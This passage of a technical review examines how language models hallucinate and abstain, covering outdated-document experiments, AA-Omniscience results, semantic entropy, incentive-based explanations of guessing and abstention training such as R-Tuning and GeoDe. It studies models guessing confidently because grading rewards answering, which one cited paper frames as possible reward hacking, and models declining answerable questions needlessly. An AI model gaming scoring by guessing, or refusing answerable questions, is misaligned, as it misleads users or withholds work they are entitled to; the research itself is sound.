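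The lower figures are better evidence of misplaced trust, because many of the paper's highest rates come from prompts that explicitly tell the model to follow the outdated document. In those cases, a model that follows the document is partly doing what the user asked. Still, a third of correct answers is a lot to lose to one outdated document. Better knowledge doesn't seem to prevent the problem. In a separate stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it.

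The models seemed to have difficulty deciding whether a document still applied, but they had no trouble using documents in general. Given up-to-date documents and told to follow them, six open models answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly.

To test this, Ahmed and colleagues selected 50 cases in which official sources showed when the old rule ended. They gave four models the same old document and question twice, changing only the date on which the model was supposed to answer. The first date was before the rule ended and the second was after, so the model should have switched from the old answer to the new one. In some versions, the prompt also included the date the old rule ended. The next table shows how many percentage points the share of old answers fell from the first date to the second, where 100 would be perfect.

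| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 points | 18 points | 42 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 points | 30 points | 28 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 points | 100 points | 100 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 points | 94 points | 100 points |

With dates alone, the models hardly changed how they used the old evidence. The two larger models switched in only 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. With an explicit end date, they switched in nearly all of them.

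The first column may reflect missing knowledge as well as poor reasoning. Suppose a document from 2015 recommends a treatment that doctors abandoned in 2020. A model that never learned about the change can't tell from the dates 2018 and 2022 that the document is valid in one year and not in the other. It can only infer that the document is more likely to be outdated in 2022. The explicit end date supplies the missing fact, so the model only has to compare dates, which the large models do well. With the dates alone, the sensible response would be to hedge, but the models had to choose between the old and new answers, so the experiment can't show whether they would have hedged.

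Another of the paper's experiments let a Llama and a Qwen model express doubt by labelling each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain. The models were shown the date of the recommendation's source and the current date. Llama labelled every outdated recommendation as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 that were still current. Qwen mostly labelled the outdated ones as uncertain. Even when a model had expressed such doubt about a document, it sometimes still followed the document when answering the medical question. So a warning that a source may be old doesn't guarantee that the answer will account for its age.

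Developers can try to keep outdated pages from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents by relevance and recency, which reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The benefit was small without dates, and wrong dates could make the ranking favour outdated documents. Even accurate publication dates are only a rough guide to whether a page still applies. A chemistry textbook from 1950 is still a good source for the symbol for gold. But by the formula above, a year-old page about a football club has about an even chance of naming the current coach.

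## Abstention as a detector of hallucination

A model may give the wrong opening date for the Zenda library because it never learned the right one. A warning that office holders change can't catch that kind of error. The simplest warning is the model's refusal to answer, which flags questions it would probably get wrong. As a detector, abstention can miss errors, and it can also flag questions the model would have answered correctly.

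### Answering less to be wrong less

Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. We sort the questions into five groups of 20, from most to least confident, and the groups contain 19, 16, 12, 8 and 5 right answers. If the model declines the least confident groups first, it lowers both its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and the error rate among its answers.

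| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% | 20 |
| 80 | 55 | 25 | 31% | 30 |
| 60 | 47 | 13 | 22% | 34 |
| 40 | 35 | 5 | 13% | 30 |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 5% | 18 |

Declining the 40 least confident answers avoids 27 of the 40 errors and loses 13 of the 60 right answers. The AUROC of this model's confidence is 0.80. If its confidence were unrelated to correctness, the error rate on the questions it answered would stay at about 40% however many it declined.

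The best row of the table to choose depends on how serious an error is. The net score, which subtracts one point per error, is highest when the model answers 60 questions. If each error lost three points, the score would be highest at 40. Someone checking a drug dose should want the model to decline more often than someone doing a crossword.

A refusal in words gives only one row of such a table, because the model either answers or it doesn't. With a numerical score, such as how often sampled answers agree, a developer can produce every row and choose among them. Comparing two detectors by their error rates alone is therefore misleading when one declines far more questions than the other.

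### AA-Omniscience at launch

The best-known test of this trade-off is AA-Omniscience, which Jackson and colleagues at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. GPT-5 drafted the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models answered without a search tool, under instructions to give just the answer or to say clearly that they didn't know, because that was better than a wrong answer.

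A Google model then graded each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asked for the heating value of coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer was 24.8, while "25" was partially correct and "28.0" was incorrect.

The grader's instructions treat some hedged answers as abstentions. In one example, a model is asked who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment about fake barns. It replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, but the response counts as not attempted because the model said it didn't know. The instructions have no category for a milder hedge such as "probably Ginet", so the test measures abstention, not hedging in general.

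It also tests obscure facts much more than changing ones. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and wrote dates and version numbers into the questions so that each had a single right answer. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Fewer than 2% of the questions depended on information that first became public in 2025.

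Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus (4.8), GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. The next table shows the shares of right and wrong answers, calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates. Jackson and colleagues gave the hallucination rate of Claude 4.1 Opus in their launch announcement.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Error rate among right and wrong answers |
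|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |

GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy, but it rarely declined to answer. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 81% of the time. Claude 4.1 Opus answered slightly fewer questions correctly but came first because it declined more of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

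Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four, but the answers it gave were wrong about as often as GPT-5's. Although it abstained on about three-quarters of the questions it didn't get right, it got so few questions right that its wrong answers still outnumbered its right ones. The hallucination rate is useful to a developer who wants to know how often a model abstains when it should, perhaps so that an abstention can trigger a web search. Someone who already has an answer from the model needs the last column instead.

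These results also don't show how many of the questions Haiku declined it would have answered correctly, which we'd need to know to judge abstention as a detector. Jackson and colleagues ran the test only once, with a prompt that allowed refusals throughout. A second run that required an answer to every question, like the one Pan and colleagues used, would provide that number.

A model's size didn't determine how well it abstained. Larger models tended to be more accurate but didn't have consistently lower hallucination rates, and Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than larger versions of Kimi K2. The best model also varied by field, with Claude 4.1 Opus leading in law and software, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A developer who chooses a model for its caution should therefore test it on the subject it will be used for.

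### What a low hallucination rate costs

Models can sometimes decline to answer much more often with almost no loss of accuracy. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the new model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy fell only from 56% to 55%. VentureBeat had given hallucination rates of 88% and 85% for Google's earlier models. If Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88%, the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from about 39% to about 23%. A rate of 85% gives the same 16-point drop, so in either case the new model avoided about 16 wrong answers for every right answer it lost.

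The drawback is much clearer for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* gives its results on AA-Omniscience next to those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The last three rows of the table follow from the first two.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 51% | 63% |
| Hallucination rate | 15% | 51% |
| Wrong | 7% | 19% |
| Declined or partly right | 42% | 18% |
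| Net score | 44 | 44 |

Argon gave about 12 fewer wrong answers and 12 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Astra, so they tie on the net score. Astra is the better choice for anyone who values a right answer more than they mind a wrong one, and Argon is better for anyone with the opposite preference.

Argon's refusals were not random. If Astra had declined questions at random until it answered as few as Argon did, it would have got about 45% of all questions right and 13% wrong. Argon got more right and fewer wrong. The comparison can't show how many questions Argon declined but could have answered correctly, because some of the 12-point gap in accuracy may come from facts that Astra learned and Argon didn't.

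These figures almost certainly come from the original questions. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced a new version, described in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, that dropped questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on it because the remaining questions are harder, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

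On 1 November 2026, a different model led each of the three rankings for version 1.1. Gemini 4 Carbon, another Google model, had the highest net score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

The published scores imply that the first two models behave differently. Fable's net score of 46 means that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined or partly answered only 10%. Carbon's net score and its 11% hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered the other 37%. Among questions that each model got either right or wrong, the error rate was about 24% for Fable and 7% for Carbon.

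Argon's accuracy on version 1.1 was at most about 49%. Its hallucination rate was 4%, and its net score was no higher than Fable's 46, because it was not among the three models with the highest net scores. It therefore declined or only partly answered at least roughly half of the questions. Its accuracy was at least 19 points below Fable's. If the two models know about as much, that gap is due to the abstentions that keep Argon's hallucination rate very low.

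The fall in Argon's own rate from 15% to 4% is harder to explain. The hallucination rate excludes right answers, so removing questions that nearly every model gets right should barely affect it. The model or its settings may have changed between the two tests, or the removed questions may have included many on which Argon was overconfident.

A very low hallucination rate can also come from a model that knows very little. In an earlier ranking from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. It must have declined almost every question it couldn't answer, and those were probably most of the test, because a model that small has probably learned few of these specialist facts.

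How much this matters depends on how a score combines the measures. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the company's overall Intelligence Index, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination. A model that declined every question would get the full 5 points for avoiding hallucination, the same total as a model that answered half of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on the rest.

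### Questions that nobody should answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer that some expert knows. *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests a wider range of reasons to abstain. Its 20 question sets include questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise, omit a necessary detail, or depend on opinion or outdated information. "Why did Ruritania abolish its navy?" has a false premise if Ruritania never had a navy, and even a model that knows everything about the country should decline to give a reason.

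Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Their most discussed result is that reasoning fine-tuning, which trains a model to work through a problem at length before answering, lowered abstention by 24% on average where the models should have abstained. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the main subjects developers train such models on.

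A model that abstains less often may have become worse at telling which questions to decline, or it may be equally good at this but more willing to answer, which would only move it up the table at the start of this section. A model that is more willing to answer makes up for some of its extra errors by declining fewer questions it could have answered. But Kirichenko and colleagues report that most abstentions in their tests were justified, so the models had few needless abstentions to eliminate and probably lost more than they gained by answering more often.

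Some later results show the opposite pattern. With more thinking, GPT-5.2 abstained more often in the test by Fan and colleagues, and GPT-5's hedges improved in the one by Tao and colleagues. Both tests compared one model with itself at different amounts of thinking, while the 24% compares models before and after a particular kind of training, so neither result is a failed replication. Training could make a model too ready to answer even if the same model is more cautious when it thinks longer.

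How reasoning affects abstention probably depends on what the training rewarded, and a figure from early-2025 models is weak evidence of how a current model behaves.

### Detectors that ignore the wording

A developer doesn't have to rely on what the model writes. One alternative is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A common version, semantic entropy, works in three steps:

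1. The program samples several answers to the question.
2. A second, smaller language model checks which of the answers imply each other, and the program puts those in one group. "Anna Sapt" and "It's Prime Minister Sapt" would go together.
3. The program computes how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. If it is all in one group, the entropy is low.

The question about gold would produce one group of answers and the question about the Zenda library several, so the program would flag the answers about the library. It would not flag an outdated name such as Anna Sapt.

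In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this method with the wording of the answers, using models from Meta's Llama 2 family. They measured the wording by counting the words in each answer that appeared on a standard list of hedges, such as "perhaps" and "maybe". The prompt did not ask for hedges. The next table gives the AUROC of both detectors for the chat versions of the models.

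| Task | Hedge words | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to trivia questions | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Wrong answers about scholarly knowledge | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Wrong answers about a supplied passage | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to yes-or-no questions that need several steps | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Wrong answers in school mathematics | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Questions that have no answer | 0.75 | 0.60 |

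For ordinary factual questions, semantic entropy is a far better detector of hallucination than hedge words, which do no better than chance. When the model declined the quarter of trivia questions with the highest entropy, its accuracy on the rest rose from 84.4% to 92.6%. Per 100 questions, it avoided about 10 of its 16 errors but lost about 15 right answers. Declining only the most uncertain 5% raised accuracy to 86.0%, though slightly more than half of those declined answers would have been right.

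In the last row, by contrast, hedge words did better. Its questions come from SelfAware and include ones like "What color iPhone did Einstein prefer?" A filter based on hedge words caught nearly half of the unanswerable questions and wrongly flagged 10% of the answerable ones. One possible reason is that a model can answer such a question consistently. If it replies ten times that nobody can know, often with a "perhaps", the ten answers agree and their entropy is low, so only the hedge words indicate that the question is unanswerable. In these models, hedging seems to have depended more on whether a question looked answerable than on whether the model had learned the answer.

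The filter's warnings would be less reliable in everyday use. If 50 of 1,000 questions had no answer, it would flag about 25 of them and 95 answerable questions, so four in five of its warnings would be false alarms.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest, but unprompted hedges have remained weak. In 2026, Sadi and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.56 for them. Hedges did much better when Tao and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for them, but the models and questions were different, so these hedges can't be compared fairly with semantic entropy.

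Tomani and colleagues found that the chat versions of models, which developers had trained to give responses that people prefer, were more confident and varied their answers less than the versions without this training. Yet semantic entropy separated right from wrong trivia answers at least as well after the training (0.85) as before it (0.78). A detector only needs to rank answers by confidence, so that ranking can remain useful even when the model's percentages become less trustworthy.

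### Judging the question before answering it

Sampling requires the model to write several answers before the program can decide whether to show one. Query-level uncertainty avoids this by estimating from the question alone whether the model can answer it. Chen and colleagues, for example, ask the model whether it can answer and use the probability of "Yes" as the estimate.

Their full method, Internal Confidence, also uses the model's intermediate layers. At each layer, and at each of the last few pieces of text in the prompt, it computes how probable "Yes" would be if the model had to respond from that point. It then averages these probabilities, giving the most weight to the final layer and the last piece of text.

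On trivia, Internal Confidence had an AUROC of 0.65 for the small Phi-3-mini, 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.72 for Qwen2.5-14B. Using the intermediate layers made no difference for Phi but a large one for Llama, which scored 0.55 with the final "Yes" alone. Internal Confidence scores are only good for ranking questions. Their calibration error on trivia was about 25 points for the two larger models, so a developer shouldn't show them as percentages.

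Chen and colleagues compared the method with several that need a written answer, using school mathematics problems and the Qwen model.

| Detector | AUROC | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.685 | 25.1 seconds |
| Internal Confidence | 0.668 | 0.3 seconds |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.655 | 9.8 seconds |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.652 | 22.3 seconds |
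| Semantic entropy | 0.600 | 151.8 seconds |

The paper's text reports the best AUROC for Internal Confidence, but in its table the probability of the whole answer scores slightly higher. The paper also lists as a limitation that the method still lags behind those that use the answer. The method's real advantage is speed, and the time saved grows with the length of the answer. It would save much less time on short factual questions, where an answer such as a prime minister's name takes a fraction of a second to write, than on mathematics problems, whose solutions can run to several paragraphs.

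Semantic entropy ranked near the bottom here, despite doing so well on trivia. It also did badly on mathematics in the older study, scoring 0.43. A developer therefore can't assume a detector that works for one kind of question will work for another.

A score that takes little compute is most useful for deciding what to do next. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues let Phi-3-mini answer trivia questions directly when its Internal Confidence was high, and gave the model web search results when its confidence was low. In another, they passed the low-confidence questions to a larger model. In both cases they found a threshold at which the system used the extra help less often without losing accuracy. A needless flag does little harm in such a system, because the person still gets an answer.

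Probes of a model's activations also don't depend on the wording. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes outperformed the models' stated confidence on the same factual questions. But a probe needs labelled examples and can do much worse on questions unlike them, as Kadavath and colleagues' trained predictor did on passages from stories.

Someone who can only send questions and read answers can't use probes or Internal Confidence, but can still sample several answers. For ordinary factual questions, sampling has the best record when compared with unprompted hedging. Hedges deserve more attention when a question may have no answer at all.

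## Why models guess, and what training to abstain changes

A detector catches some of a model's wrong guesses but doesn't stop the model from guessing. To change that habit, a developer needs some idea of its cause. The best-known explanation is in OpenAI's paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They argue that learning to predict text makes some errors unavoidable at first, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing.

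"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with the example of co-author Adam Kalai's birthday. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn.

### Facts that appear only once

The first part of the argument is about base models, which have been trained only to predict text. The training text is assumed to contain no errors, so the models' mistakes can't come from copying false statements.

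Kalai and colleagues compare writing a correct answer with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given answer is valid. They test the model on a mixture, half valid responses and half random wrong ones. The model "accepts" a response if it gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible wrong responses. They then prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid responses ÷ wrong responses) − δ.

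Suppose the question is about the birthday of someone who appears nowhere in the training text, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the model accepts a date only if its probability is above 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, so the model rejects them all, including the right one, and misjudges half of the test. The formula doubles that half to 100%, then subtracts 2/364 because there are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. Since δ is zero here, the formula gives an error rate of at least 99.5%. The true rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

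The term δ is the difference between how often responses that the model accepts appear in its output and how often they appear in the training text. The paper calls a small δ a form of calibration, but this is much weaker than the sense used so far, in which confidence matches accuracy. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

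The researchers estimate how many facts a model will be missing by counting singletons, which are questions that the training text answers exactly once. Suppose the text contains ten statements of someone's birthday. Four are about Anna Sapt, three are about Josef Marek, and three librarians have one each, so the singleton rate is 3/10.

We can use this number to estimate what is missing from the text. If we set aside one of the ten statements at random, there is a 30% chance that it is about a person whom the other nine don't mention. So if we collected another statement from the same sources, there would be roughly a 30% chance that it was about someone new. A model can memorise the birthdays of the singletons, the three librarians, and still fail on these new people.

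According to the paper's summary, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The theorem behind this subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* from that figure, where *N* is the number of training statements. With δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8% for a million statements and about 18% for 100 million. The theorem guarantees nothing for our ten statements, so they only illustrate the idea.

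Opening dates of small-town libraries are a good candidate for this kind of error, but the name of Ruritania's prime minister is not, because thousands of articles name Anna Sapt and her singleton rate is therefore close to zero. That answer may still be out of date. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the questions come from the same distribution as the training text, which stops being true once someone else takes office.

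Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. As OpenAI's paper points out, a program with a list of stored answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate, though it would predict text badly. In a talk on the paper, Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

The second part of the argument explains why later training hasn't done so. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, a guess earns *p* points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is only the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a stranger's birthday. This is why Model A, which never hedged, beat the more careful Model B on accuracy in the earlier example.

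Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade each response from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an abstention could score lower than a fair answer with some hallucinations.

They argue that a separate test for hallucination doesn't solve this, because a developer who improves on it may lose points on all the others. Search doesn't fully solve it either, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever a search fails to produce a clear answer.

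### A penalty for being wrong

The remedy they propose is to subtract points for errors and to tell the model how many. Let *t* be the confidence that we want the model to have before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, though the preprint mistakenly gives 2. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

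| Confidence required | Cost of an error | Average score if 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

Penalties for errors are an old idea. India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT used them, as does AA-Omniscience's net score, in the second row of the table. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in each question's instructions in existing benchmarks. One model can then be best under every scoring rule by changing how often it abstains, which the researchers call behavioural calibration. Without a stated penalty, a cautious model will win under one rule and a bold one under another.

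*Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the code for a follow-up paper, describes how to test models under different penalties for errors. The code puts the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA to four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. If the prompt mentions the scoring, the models have to answer again for each penalty; otherwise, the same answers can be rescored. The code also tests a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent.

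Under ordinary grading, a developer might reject such a safeguard even if it raises the net score, because it lowers accuracy whenever it withholds a right answer.

A penalty can't help if the model's confidence is wrong, though. A model with 90% confidence in answers that are right only half the time will answer at a threshold of 75% and lose a point per question on average. The same problem arises with facts that change. In the earlier example, 18 months after its cutoff, a model had 99% confidence in Anna Sapt's name, which had a 68% chance of being right. With a three-point penalty, that answer loses 0.28 points on average if the answer key is current, but earns 0.96 if the key is as old as the training text.

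The proposal also leaves out most hedges, such as "Anna Sapt, as of my last update". It sorts responses into right, wrong and "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this omits answers that are vague, ask for clarification or express partial doubt.

### Whether grading explains the guessing

The arithmetic shows that guessing is the best strategy under the usual grading, but not that the grading causes models to guess. They might also guess because they can't tell which facts they lack, in which case a better scoring rule would change less.

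According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), Kalai and colleagues name both causes, the missing fact and the reward for answering, but don't separate them empirically. The paper's experiment compares obscure but real items with unanswerable ones. The model should be about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but what counts as an honest reply differs. The paper presents this as a complement to the theory, not a correction.

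*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) likewise treats "rewards favor answering" as a hypothesis. It proposes testing this by randomly assigning different rewards and measuring hallucinations, useful answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions. The last two measurements would show whether a reward had merely produced another Model C.

Some of the evidence fits the explanation. AbstentionBench found less abstention after reasoning training, which usually rewards right final answers. But developers whose models compete on much the same benchmarks have released models that abstain at very different rates. On AA-Omniscience, for example, Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained far more often than GPT-5. So the usual grading may encourage guessing, but it doesn't force developers to build models that guess. The grading has also changed a little since the 2025 survey of benchmarks,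 as Artificial Analysis now includes hallucination in its overall index.

### Training a model to decline

Developers don't have to wait for better benchmarks, because they can train a model to abstain directly. An early method called R-Tuning, from 2024, is still a common baseline. It works as follows:

1. The researchers ask the model a large set of questions and compare its answers with a key.
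2. They label a question "known" if the model got it right and "unknown" if it got it wrong.
3. They keep the right answer as the target for each known question, and replace the target for each unknown one with "I don't know".
4. They train the model further on these questions and targets.

Training a model to abstain is meant to teach it what the questions it can't answer have in common, so that it also declines new questions of that kind. This works much better than telling the model to abstain in the prompt. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, compared the two using a reliability score that is high only if a model both answers what it knows and declines what it doesn't. On trivia, a small Llama model scored 48.8 out of 100 when the prompt told it to abstain if uncertain, and 74.4 after R-Tuning.

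### Mislabelled borderline questions

R-Tuning bases each label on a single answer, which is a poor test of knowledge when the model is right only some of the time. Suppose a model gives the right year for the Zenda library in 9 of 20 attempts, and does equally well on a library in the next town. If its one graded answer is right for Zenda and wrong for the other library, R-Tuning trains it to commit to an answer in the first case and decline in the second. The model's internal state may be almost the same in both cases, so the two training examples contradict each other.

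An and colleagues call this borderline region the gray zone, and their method, GeoDe, removes it from the training data. They first train a probe on 10,000 trivia questions to separate known questions from unknown ones using the model's activations. The probe draws a boundary between the two groups. For each remaining question, they compute the distance from that boundary,

distance = |*w* · *x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖,

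where *x* is the list of activations and *w* and *b* are the numbers that the probe learned. They keep the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary and discard the rest. The side on which a question falls decides whether its target is the right answer or "I don't know".

The discarded questions seem to be the unclear ones. The probe's AUROC was below 0.6, close to chance, on those nearest the boundary. Training Qwen3-8B on the quarter of questions nearest the boundary, instead of the farthest quarter, lowered its reliability score on trivia from 77.6 to 73.2.

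The improvement over R-Tuning was modest, from 75.0 to 77.6 for the same model. A stricter version of R-Tuning, which asks the model each question ten times and keeps only the questions it always answers correctly or always answers incorrectly, reached 76.2. Repeated sampling therefore gave nearly half of the gain without a probe.

All the methods did badly on SimpleQA, whose questions are much harder. The best reliability score was 31.2 for Llama and 22.8 for Qwen. After R-Tuning, Llama got 96.1 on the part of the score that measures declining questions it can't answer, but this is little evidence that it can distinguish the obscure facts it has learned from those it hasn't. If Llama could answer 5% of the questions, it would get about 97 on that part by declining all of them.

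An and colleagues also tested questions that have no good answer. When the probe read the activations at the end of the question, Qwen declined 94.5% of questions about invented things after GeoDe training, compared with 78.2% after R-Tuning. On questions with false premises about real things, the rates were almost the same, at 67.6% with GeoDe and 67.5% with R-Tuning. The researchers suggest that familiar things give the model an illusion of knowledge, much as the recognition account would predict.

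### The cost in needless hedges

The clearest figures on the downside of training to abstain come from a test in which the model also received a document containing the answer. Here, "unknown" means that the untrained model got the question wrong despite having the document. The GeoDe row is for the version whose probe reads the activations after the model has answered. The last two columns show results per 100 questions with the penalties above applied.

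| Llama or Qwen model given the right document | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before abstention training | 71.2% | 28.8% | 0% | 42 | −15 |
| R-Tuning | 61.0% | 11.8% | 27.2% | 49 | 26 |
| GeoDe | 55.8% | 9.2% | 35.0% | 47 | 28 |

Both methods eliminated more wrong answers than right ones. GeoDe declined to answer more often than R-Tuning, so it scores lower when the penalty for an error is one point and higher when the penalty is three.

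Based on estimates from the paper's detailed scores, R-Tuning declined roughly 18% of the questions that the model could answer before training (needless hedges) and about half of those that it couldn't (justified hedges). For GeoDe, the rates were about 22% and 68%. So GeoDe was better at choosing what to decline, and it also declined more overall.

GeoDe doesn't score best in every comparison. Another baseline used a probe's labels without discarding the borderline questions. The version that reads the activations before the answer got 67.3% right and 13.0% wrong. It scores 54 with a penalty of one point per wrong answer, which is better than either method in the table, and 28 with a penalty of three.

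How cautious a model becomes also depends on the mix of training examples. When An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 questions and raised the share labelled "known", both right answers and hallucinations increased. They conclude that this kind of training can't eliminate needless abstention and hallucination at the same time. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the balance may differ in larger ones.

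Abstention training can also interfere with search. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues studied models that receive retrieved documents with each question. In one example, a model asked when the 2022 Winter Olympics end can answer without a document, but replies "I don't know" when given an irrelevant passage about bobsleigh. R-Tuning made this problem worse.

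Zhou and colleagues reduced it with a different training method. They put both helpful and irrelevant documents into the training prompts, and trained the model to say "I don't know" only when neither it nor the documents had the answer. Better refusals still didn't always come with better calibration or more correct answers.

### Rewarding abstention and honest confidence

In the methods described so far, the model learns from example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. As with grading, the effect depends on how answers are scored. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else, including abstaining, earns 0, training favours guessing. If wrong answers instead receive a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), training favours abstaining whenever the chance of being right is below *t*.

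A penalty for wrong answers can also make a model decline too often. Suppose a model is right on 40% of questions but can't tell which ones. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and declining scores zero, then each answer loses 1.4 points on average, and the best policy is to decline every question. Training would then produce Model C, which never hallucinates because it never answers. To keep the useful answers, the model needs some way to tell which questions it can answer.

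A reward can also apply to the confidence that a model states. Let *c* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *q* be the stated confidence. One possible reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

If the model has a 30% chance of being right about the Zenda library but gives its confidence as 95%, it scores about −0.33 on average. If it gives 30%, it scores 0.09. Reporting the true probability, *p*, always gives the highest average score, which is *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Under this approach the model still gives its best guess, with a warning, whereas a penalty for errors would make it withhold the guess.

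### Labels that go out of date

All of these methods need an answer key, and if a fact changes over time, its answer in the key is correct only as of a particular date. What the model learns from the training depends on whether the key is older or newer than the model's information.

| The model answers | The key says | Label | What training teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna Sapt" | Anna Sapt | Known | Commit to the name |
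| "Anna Sapt" | Josef Marek | Unknown | Decline |
| "Josef Marek" | Anna Sapt | Unknown | Decline, though the answer is current |

The first row suggests a side effect, although this is an inference from how the labels work, not a result these papers report. If a model remembers the prime minister well, its answer will match an answer key from the same period, so the question is labeled "known" and the model is trained to give her name without a hedge. After she leaves office, the model may be more likely to give the outdated answer without a hedge than it was before this training. Removing borderline questions could strengthen the effect, because it leaves the questions on which the model's internal signal is clearest, which probably include questions about well-remembered office holders.

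The effect may be small if the training set has few such questions, and TriviaQA, which An and colleagues used for training, has very few. But questions with stable answers could still teach the model a general rule that it doesn't need to hedge when it recalls a name easily.

Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same questions. For facts that change over time, they would label the first copy's answers by correctness alone and train the second to give a dated answer, such as "Anna Sapt, as of my last update". They would then ask both copies who holds offices that changed hands after the cutoff, and who held the same offices in past years. If the inference is right, the first copy should give more outdated answers without hedging. The questions about past years would show whether the second copy had learned to date its answers only where the date matters.

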